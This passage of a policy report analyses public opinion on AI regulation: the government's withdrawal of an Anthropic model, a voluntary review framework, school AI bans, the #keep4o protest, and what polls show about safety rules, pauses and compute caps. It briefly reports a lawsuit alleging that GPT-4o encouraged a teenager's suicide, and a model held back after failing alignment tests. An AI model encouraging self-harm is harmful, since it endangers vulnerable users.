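The quickest organised protest came from cybersecurity professionals. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, led an open letter asking the government to restore the models. It had more than 40 signatures by that Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, who could use other models. Defense One (2026) reported that they also asked for a democratic rule-making process for AI policy.

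Other security specialists found fault with the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, said its claims contradicted each other and that most defenders could not have used Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the government's order, but criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had previously called a threat.

In Wilson's terms, these people each had a lot at stake, and they organised within two days. The documented opposition came from professionals. AP, Axios and SC Media report no petition, boycott or rally by ordinary users, though all three were writing in the first days and some subscribers surely complained online.

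A poll taken during the withdrawal helps to explain this. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June. Only 51% had heard of Claude, and about 9% had used any version of it in the previous month. When asked whom they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

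The same respondents sounded much surer about the general principle:

| Question | Answer favouring the government | No opinion or unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Should the federal government be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk? | 81% | Not offered |
| Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% | 35% |
| Whom do you trust more to judge this model? | 30% | 56% |

Part of the fall is due to the design of the questions. The first had no "unsure" option, and its wording assumed that somebody had already found a risk, which was the point Anthropic and the government disagreed about. The drop from 49% to 30% is harder to explain this way, because both of those questions allowed people to decline. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) opens its discussion of trust with the finding that roughly twice as many people trusted the government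 as trusted Anthropic, but that comparison covers only the 44% who picked a side. An official who read only the 81% figure might think the public had demanded the June order, when most people had no view of it.

### A voluntary framework that the public cannot read

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models. The signing almost did not happen. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to a ceremony in May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, had phoned that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China take the lead.

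That same month, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement had urged the president to make testing mandatory. They claimed to speak for voters who distrust Silicon Valley, and may well have done so. Trump instead postponed an order that called only for voluntary testing. The version he signed twelve days later gave the government up to 30 days with a new model instead of 90, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

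According to the Federation of American Scientists, the order lets companies submit an unreleased frontier model for an assessment of its abilities and risks up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Classified tests led by the National Security Agency determine which models qualify, based on capability rather than compute. Citizens therefore can't look up the American threshold as they can the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP.

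Commentators disagree about whether the system is voluntary in practice. The order rules out any licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block one that had no basis in statute. But Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration achieved the same result by other means. On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July. OpenAI had agreed to the limited release, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market.

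These two positions are compatible. The executive order cannot compel anyone, but export controls can, and every developer now knows the government is willing to use them. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank with little sympathy for Trump, but Sacks shared its fear of de facto licensing. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure and court review.

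Pressure to open up the process came from the same sorts of people who had shaped it. Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published a letter of 3 August to three cabinet secretaries and several White House officials about access to AI models. The administration reportedly finished the framework at about that time and declined to publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to release it. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to see it.

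Some of the 28 organisations have large memberships, but signing a letter required nothing of their members. Culpepper's "quiet politics" describes rules that voters could keep track of if they cared to. Here, even interested voters could not have kept track of the terms, which nobody outside the process had read, and it is hard to see what slogan a popular campaign could use against them.

### Releases that companies held back

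Companies also limited deployment without being ordered to. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited a few weeks for a new model.

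Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. SB 27 would make this wait a legal duty for the largest developers. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that delaying the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

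The best-documented pressure for such limits came from inside the companies. Axios reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Employees know what the models do and can threaten to leave. Subscribers don't know what a withheld model could do or how badly it failed its tests.

People seem to like companies restraining themselves. In February 2026, ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, published a poll of 1,976 American adults about Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Some 67% said that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even when the government disagrees. In June, 49% told Verasight that government should have the final say. The company wanted the restriction in February and the government wanted it in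 June, so many respondents may have sided with whichever was being more careful. That would be good news for supporters of limits, but the polls would then be weak evidence of which institution people trust.

A company can also drop a voluntary limit without a vote, a hearing or a court case. Anyone who wanted Anthropic's 14-day wait to last would have to persuade Anthropic or support a law like SB 27.

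### AI bans in New York and Los Angeles schools

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI in September 2026. New York City banned its elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, which produces text and images. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Education Week reported both decisions in "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?"

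Parents had been organising in both cities well before then. Schools Beyond Screens, a group of Los Angeles parents, had campaigned since 2025 for children to spend less classroom time on devices. In New York, Leonie Haimson of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy and other advocates had opposed the spread of AI in schools, partly because of what companies might do with children's data. These parents gave up their own time, unlike most people who tell pollsters they want AI regulated. They could also take their complaints to school board meetings, and in Los Angeles voters elect the board.

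It is less certain that the parents caused the bans. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT within about six weeks of its release in November 2022, before parents had much time to form a view, and New York dropped its block in May 2023. Administrators had therefore shown that they would ban AI, and allow it again, largely on their own judgement. Los Angeles had also had a bad experience with Ed, a chatbot for students that it launched in March 2024. Within a few months, the company that built it was collapsing. Parents most likely made a ban politically safe for officials who already had reasons to want one, but the order of events does not prove this.

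The role of teachers' unions is harder to establish. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers and its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers, announced an academy to train teachers in using AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A union with such a partnership seems unlikely to lead a campaign for a ban. It could still consistently support one, because the academy trains adults and New York's ban applies to younger children. The union's documented action before September was to bargain for a say in how teachers would use AI, rather than to keep AI out.

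Most of the people who lost access were too young to vote, and many could still use AI at home. This probably made the bans easier to impose than equally strict limits on adults. It also means that the absence of a student revolt would be poor evidence that students agreed with the bans.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

By contrast, adults complained in large numbers when they lost a model they were fond of. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, from the choices in ChatGPT. Users protested on Reddit and X, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some had built their working routines around the model, and others described it as a friend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that paying subscribers could use GPT-4o again, and the company restored it within days.

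In "Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human" (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Lai found that people resisted mainly because they depended on the model for work or were emotionally attached to it. Losing the choice between models was an important trigger that turned private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. Users mobilised in little more than a day, without needing an advocacy group to start the protest. But the study sampled people who had posted, so it cannot show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users cared.

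In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share amounted to several hundred thousand people, a fair example of Converse's issue publics. They protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It had given two weeks' notice and had newer models to offer, and many of those who complained in August had presumably moved on.

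Some people had also mobilised to have GPT-4o restrained. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the model had encouraged him. Several more families sued in November. Far fewer people sued than posted under #keep4o, but suing takes much more effort than writing a post.

In September 2026, subscribers with a more abstract complaint sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The plaintiffs have to show an actual agreement, because each company may decide on its own to slow down. The harm would also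 be difficult to price, since nobody knows what a delayed model would have been worth to them.

The plaintiffs filed the case ten days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra and more than two months before Anthropic announced its delay, so they were suing over talk of a slowdown and could not cite a model they had lost. A lawsuit needs only a few plaintiffs and a willing law firm, and American antitrust law allows winners to claim three times their losses plus legal fees. Lawyers would have reason to bring such a case even if no subscriber would have joined a protest. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued most of the same companies with the opposite aim of stopping them from developing more advanced models.

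### Losing a service and gaining safety

People will probably fight harder to keep a service than to gain some safety. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had just been given a mug wanted about seven dollars to sell it, while others would pay only about three dollars to buy one. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Paul Pierson found a similar pattern in politics, where Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had trouble cutting programmes whose recipients were ready to defend them.

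The GPT-4o protest fits the idea that people resist losing what they already have, but the response to Fable 5's withdrawal does not. If owning a mug for a few minutes makes people want to keep it, three days with a frontier model should have been enough too. One difference is that GPT-4o's users had had fifteen months to build habits and attachments. Another is that Anthropic's other models kept working, so most people who lost Fable 5 could carry on with something nearly as good. The security chiefs said they could not, and they were the ones who organised. The target of a protest may also matter, since OpenAI could restore a model in days to please its subscribers, whereas cancelling a Claude subscription would have punished the wrong party.

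Some people who want safety do mobilise. The parents in Los Angeles and New York campaigned for restrictions, and the bereaved families went to court. They wanted protection from harm they could already see happening to children, in some cases their own, so they too were reacting to a loss. People have the least reason to act when a limit would protect them from a disaster that has not happened, because they will never know whether it saved them.

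These are only a few cases, and online protests are easier for journalists to find than parents' meetings. Still, they suggest that a compute cap would anger users less than withdrawing a popular model, because a cap like the one in SB 27 takes away nothing that subscribers already have.

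## What polls find on safety standards, pauses and bans

Few people have ever lost an AI service to a regulator, so most of the evidence on public opinion about stricter limits comes from polls. American pollsters asked about AI rules many times in 2025 and 2026, and majorities nearly always chose the stricter side. It is much harder to tell how strict they wanted the rules to be, because support for a ban among the same voters can appear strong or weak depending on the other options in the question.

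### The same ban wins by 46 points and loses by 45

The best example is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters taken on 10 and 11 June 2026, just after Anthropic released Fable 5 and just before the government restricted it. Respondents came from opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, and the margin of error was plus or minus 4.2 points.

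Voters compared three policies, two at a time. Under "no regulation", anyone who used AI to break the law would be solely responsible, and developers would face no new rules. Under mandatory standards ("regulatory guardrails" in the questionnaire), developers would have to build in protections against extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI escaping human control. Under the ban, building systems more powerful than existing ones would be illegal "for the time being", until research showed they would be safe.

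Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. When the same description of the ban was paired with no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%.

The second choices of people who favoured standards help to explain the reversal. If voters ranked the three policies consistently and nobody put standards last, the 21% who preferred the ban to standards would also have preferred it to no regulation. The ban's other 42 points must then have come from people whose first choice was standards. No regulation would have had 8% of first choices and gained another 9 points from supporters of standards. On these assumptions, the ban led no regulation by 42 to 9 among supporters of standards who had a second choice.

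The institute interprets the 63% more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for a ban. That fits the numbers, but it also supports the institute's own preference for binding standards. A campaigner for a ban could reply that in Washington the real alternative was close to no regulation, since Congress had not passed a law regulating AI. The 66% to 21% result is more relevant in California or the European Union, which already have standards for the largest developers. Whoever chooses the two options put to a vote therefore has considerable influence over whether a ban looks popular.

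The institute also says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". These three questions did not, though several others in the survey did. The description of standards mentioned bioweapons and human control but not cost, delay or red tape, so the 78% who chose standards over no regulation is probably near the most support such a policy can get.

### Eight ways of asking about oversight

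The institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) give the full wording and the share who were not sure.

| What voters considered | For oversight | Against, or for the lighter option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Required safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
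| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review, compared to that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

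A 19-point range is too wide to be sampling error. The objections included in some questions explain part of it, but not all. Support for required safety tests run by companies was 12 points higher than support for testing by government experts, even though both questions included critics' warnings about slower innovation and government influence. The two questions also differ in other ways, so nobody can tell from this survey which difference mattered.

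A comparison with another pollster suggests how much wording can add to support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The AI Policy Institute found 65% support for a formal review before release when its question set out the objections and offered a "not sure" option. The two groups of respondents were not identical, and "independent" is an attractive word, but the 24-point gap is unlikely to reflect considered opinions about the difference between the two proposals.

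Support for regulation can also depend on the reason given for it. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 68% wanted government to regulate AI to ensure public safety, while 61% wanted it to do so to ensure economic stability.

To check its methods, the institute paid YouGov, an established polling company, to repeat some of its questions word for word in 2023, and the results were close. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* describes the institute's own January 2026 polls of competitive House districts and Senate states, which found 81% for standards in both and 6% to 8% for no regulation. These checks make it unlikely that the June result was peculiar to one panel. They can't show whether the wording tilted the answers, because each check kept the same wording.

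### Other pollsters and their interests

News organisations have less at stake in any particular policy, although they do want a result worth reporting. Fox News (2026) paid for a poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm. The firms drew names at random from a national voter file, a sounder method than recruiting volunteers online. In the poll, 78% called it extremely or very urgent for government to address AI regulation. Voters also said by 80% to 19% that regulation should protect public interests "even if it slows innovation", rather than promote innovation even if that increases risks to the public. Both options came with a drawback, but the drawbacks were unequal, because slower innovation is vague and few people will choose more public risk.

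*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) also reports that 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. Similarly, the AI Policy Institute found in June that 50% of voters under 35 preferred required government review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Older people are more likely to vote, so politicians may hear more demand for AI rules than a survey of all adults would find.

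Reuters' October 2026 poll, commissioned from Ipsos after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, found that 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, 54% thought the same of Congress, and 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises the main result, and 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll, gives the detailed figures. The poll is good evidence of dissatisfaction, but voters can think Congress takes AI risks too lightly without favouring a pause.

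A Quinnipiac University poll found that nearly eight in ten of 1,202 adults favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the safety risks better, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The university has no obvious interest in the answer, but the figure would include both people who want a six-week delay and people who want AI development to end.

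The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all mental tasks. It also organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is based on interviews with 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. Of these, 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or should never be developed. On another question, the same share favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

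The institute saw these results as "a clear mandate" for caution. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey, shows that 30% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, so more than half of the 64% would accept it after proof of safety. These positions differ because proof of safety would not lift a permanent ban.

Respondents had also just read a briefing about AI that could outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve itself. It said many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take months or even weeks. The briefing mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, and majorities later rated the benefits a good reason for development and the risks a good reason against it. Many people would not have understood the question without some explanation, but the briefing means the survey measures what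 Americans might think after a short introduction to the subject, which most have never had.

The institute's claim that only 5% support the "status quo" is less fair. Those 5% wanted advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible". Others chose development through normal business processes, which might reasonably describe what the companies were already doing.

Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again a year later. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Mousicos presents the survey as the firm's own and names no outside client. Bryson Gillette sells advice on public affairs and communications, so a poll that gets into the news a week before an election is useful advertising. In 2025 people could answer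 "not until it is safe", while the later result concerned companies building superintelligence at all, so the drop from 64% to 58% does not mean that opposition had weakened.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers a September poll on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. That 68% is far above the 21% who chose the AI Policy Institute's ban over standards, and close to the 63% who chose it over no regulation. People who can only support or oppose a bill face much the same choice as those choosing between a ban and no regulation, because rejecting the bill leaves nothing in its place.

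### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", which seems right for its main safety questions. It questioned 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). With groups of that size, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about seven points, so the five-point difference on a guaranteed off switch may not be real.

But the institute's own figures contradict its claim that the widest partisan gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls. Given a choice between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points.

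The parties also divide more in polls about regulation in general. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group that advises on political messages, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This comparison also adds two academic sources, the University of Southern California's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) and *AI Topline* (2026) from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

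| Position | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There should be a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Standards rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| More regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| A ban rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | University of Southern California | 86% | 68% | 18 |
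| Stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |

Majorities of both parties take the stricter side on every question in the table, which is unusual in American politics, but the gap between the parties varies a lot from question to question. Many Republicans dislike the word "regulation", and a question about whether the government has done enough is partly a question about President Trump, whereas an off switch sounds like a safety feature. The small gaps at the top of the table might not last if AI limits became identified with one party.

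### How firm the answers are

Survey researchers have known for decades that some people will agree with almost any statement read to them, a tendency called agreement bias or acquiescence. It affected a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes towards AI. In that survey, 71% of Americans supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing such regulation. These figures total 108%, so at least 8% of people agreed with both statements, and the true share could have been much larger.

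When the question was reversed, opposition was 37%, which is still a minority but more than the maximum of 29% implied by the first result.

Three of the AI Policy Institute's most striking results come from statements of this kind. In its polling, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The last statement is close to the temporary ban the institute asked about, which only 21% preferred to standards. The statement sets its limit at human intelligence and the ban sets it at today's best models, so someone could consistently accept the first and reject the second. That distinction probably does not explain most of the gap in support.

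The word "illegal" may also put people off. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg found that 54% of Americans would forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% would not allow them. The two mean the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher, much as "made illegal" sounds harsher than "companies should not build".

The Future of Life Institute's survey found support for contradictory approaches to AI. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what current AI can do. Among the 15% with the lowest scores, the most popular approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. People who worked in AI and machine learning showed a similar contradiction. They liked heavy regulation best, but 52% also supported unrestricted development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could approve of incompatible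 ones. The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions avoid this problem, which is a good reason to give them more weight than its agree-or-disagree statements.

"Don't know" rates are hard to compare across polls because they depend on whether pollsters offer the option. Fewer than 1% of Fox's respondents gave no answer when asked to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, and interviewers pressed anyone who said "both" to pick one. In the AI Policy Institute's three main pairings, between 13% and 19% were not sure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two questions are easier to compare because the same 1,330 people were asked both. Only 1% were unsure whether government had regulated AI too little, too much or about right, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. People are more confident that something should happen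 than about what it should be, as answers to Verasight's questions about Fable 5 also suggested.

There are still reasons to take the general demand seriously. Pollsters with different methods and interests keep finding it, including news organisations and universities that gain nothing from AI rules. Purely random answers would not lean so consistently in one direction. Demand also seems to be growing. Navigator Research found 66% in favour of more regulation in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, with only 12% wanting less. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought this in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Sentience Institute found 49% in 2023, though the two polls may not have asked in the same way.

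### Pollsters rarely ask about compute

Polls that name compute thresholds or caps are rare. None of the AI Policy Institute's 35 questions mentions computing power, FLOP or a threshold. They refer to the "most advanced" or "most powerful" models without specifying which ones those are. The closest question was about export controls on AI software and hardware, which 64% supported and 16% opposed, with 19% not sure. Such controls restrict which countries may have the technology, but not how much of it an American company may use.

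The institute's report lists controlling access to specialised chips as one form an "off switch" might take, along with withdrawing a model from users or cutting a data centre's power. The poll question included none of this detail, so it would be wrong to count the 86% of voters who wanted an off switch as supporters of compute controls.

Fox did not ask about compute either, and the published accounts of the Reuters/Ipsos, Quinnipiac and superintelligence polls report no result on it. The closest match is again from the Sentience Institute in 2023, when 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. But the question defined the data centres by what they might produce and gave no size, so respondents could have answered based on their feelings about smarter-than-human AI.

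There is therefore no good figure for how many people would say "don't know" about a compute cap. A pollster could get an answer by leaving that option out. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. A question about capping research compute at 40% of a developer's total would probably also draw opinions from people who had never considered it.

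Even if a firm majority supported the institute's ban on systems "more powerful" than existing ones, legislators would need a way to identify those systems. They could use training compute and forbid any training run larger than the biggest so far. But as their methods improved, developers could still build more powerful models under that cap, which is the outcome voters who chose the ban wanted to prevent. Legislators could test models' abilities instead, but a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it.

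Pollsters have not yet found out whether voters would see SB 27's cap on research compute as a safety standard or as a partial ban.

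## How support changes when costs are named

People who choose strict AI rules in a poll usually give up nothing. Some pollsters have named a downside, most often slower innovation or losing a lead to China, and majorities have still chosen the rules. But those downsides fall on companies or the country as a whole. Experiments on other policies suggest that support drops faster when people are told what their household would pay.

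### Slower progress and a lead lost to China

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would let China overtake the United States. Change Research, a polling firm, put that trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive of stricter rules than Democrats or independents, though more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority accepted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development.

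Swartz concludes that voters care about both safety and staying ahead of China, and mostly pick safety when they have to choose. That is a fair reading, but falling behind was only a possible result of choosing safety. Respondents who doubted that rules would put China ahead could choose safety and feel they had given up very little.

Other pollsters got similar answers when their questions named similar costs. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology and so had no obvious reason to want this result. The other American figures come from Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). The Australian figures come from *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) by Safe AI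 Campaign, an advocacy group.

| Poll | Cost of the safer option | Chose safety | Chose speed or minimal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, United States | AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |
| Axios Harris, United States | Breakthroughs come later | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, United States | Less rapid progress to stay ahead of China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Talbot Mills, Australia | Slower innovation | 69% | 22% |

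The Australian poll gives some idea of how firm such majorities are because it asked its question in two stages. The 2,010 respondents first chose between strict rules, minimal rules, and a balanced approach with "clear rules to protect people, but still allow innovation". Only 36% chose strict rules, while 53% chose balance. The pollsters then asked the balanced group which way they leaned, "even if only slightly", and adding those who leaned towards strict rules brought the strict total to 69%. Almost half of that majority had first chosen the option that avoided the trade-off.

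People can find an argument against a rule convincing and still support the rule. In August 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland found that 74% of Americans favored requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions about people. A majority also found convincing the argument that this would be government overreach and violate companies' privacy, though that burden would fall on companies.

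### When the cost is American control

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, designed a survey to find out which costs matter. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 2,036 people surveyed in January and February 2026 rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, rated them again with costs attached, and then chose between competing positions.

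Support barely changed when questions named drawbacks for companies. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 87% rated accountability for harm as important even if it exposed companies to liability, and 86% rated verifying AI systems as important even if it slowed innovation. Agreeing was easy, because respondents could rate all twenty principles as important. Although 90% had called child safety "very important", respondents were divided over how to protect children when they had to choose between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster release with continued monitoring.

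Support fell much further on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at nearly all mental tasks. Some 83% supported slowing its development until the risks were better understood, 47% supported international cooperation, and 34% supported cooperation if the United States had to give up some control. Of the 49-point fall, 36 points came when respondents were asked about a way of reaching the goal instead of the goal itself, before any mention of losing control.

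But when Fathom asked people to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. In the AI Policy Institute's results, support for a ban also depended on the alternative offered. Someone may dislike giving up control and still prefer it to no coordination.

### No price for a compute cap

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested support for a compute cap against a stated cost to respondents' households, lost jobs, more expensive AI services or a stated loss of growth. Axios mentions that Fathom tested some principles against higher costs for taxpayers, but the policies Axios reported did not include a compute cap.

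The closest study on jobs is an experiment in Ehret's *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (2022), which used 2019 data from 932 people in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China. Each respondent saw five pairs of imaginary algorithms and had to choose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The algorithms varied randomly in seven ways, including how many jobs they threatened or created, whether they discriminated and whether they collected data without consent. The most severe job threat was a significant risk of unemployment for the respondent and people like them.

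Ehret found that economic and ethical features both strongly affected which algorithms people would prohibit, and that the balance between them varied considerably by country. However, the experiment treated unemployment as a cost of allowing AI. The only feature that resembled a cost of limiting it was the jobs an algorithm would create, which a ban would prevent. Respondents also had to prohibit one algorithm from each pair, so the experiment cannot show how many wanted a ban at all.

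Polling on data centres provides a little evidence in dollars. E&E News reports that most people who were open to having a data centre nearby would accept an increase of at most $10 to $25 a month in their energy bill. They were considering paying for more AI infrastructure, so their answers don't measure how much they value safety, but they do suggest how large an increase people will accept before they begin to object.

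### Climate agreements with a price attached

Researchers have tested prices much more thoroughly in climate policy. For *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012), the working version of a 2013 article, Bechtel and Scheve surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and Britain and 2,500 in the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, which shows people two invented options side by side and randomly varies their features to measure how much each one matters.

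Each respondent compared four pairs of global climate agreements. The agreements differed in their monthly cost to an average household, how countries shared the cost, how many countries took part, what share of emissions those countries produced, who monitored them and what penalty they faced for missing their targets. Household costs ranged from the equivalent of 0.5% to 2.5% of a country's GDP.

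| Change in the agreement | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 1% of GDP | Down 10 points |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | Up 9 points |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | Up 15 points |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | Up 5 to 7 points |
| High penalties instead of none | Down 5 points |

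Cost mattered most, and each increase reduced support by a roughly similar amount. People who already favoured international cooperation on climate change were much less sensitive to cost. Respondents always had to pick one of the two agreements, so a ten-point fall means people chose the more expensive agreement less often. It does not measure what share of the public would accept either agreement.

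The researchers also asked how people would vote on each agreement in a referendum. Jordan (2013) reports in *A new approach to making climate treaties work* that better design turned majority rejection into majority acceptance in three of the four countries and raised American support from 29% to 47%. So a policy that costs people money can still win support if they think it will work and that others are paying their share.

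The results for individual countries suggest that an effect per dollar estimated from this experiment would not apply to a compute cap. For an agreement costing 1% of GDP, Americans saw a price of $107 a month and Britons saw £30. Another $10 a month reduced American support by 1.7 points, while another £10 reduced British support by 6.3 points, a difference far too large for the exchange rate to explain. People seem to have reacted more to whether a price was high or low among those they were shown than to the amount of money.

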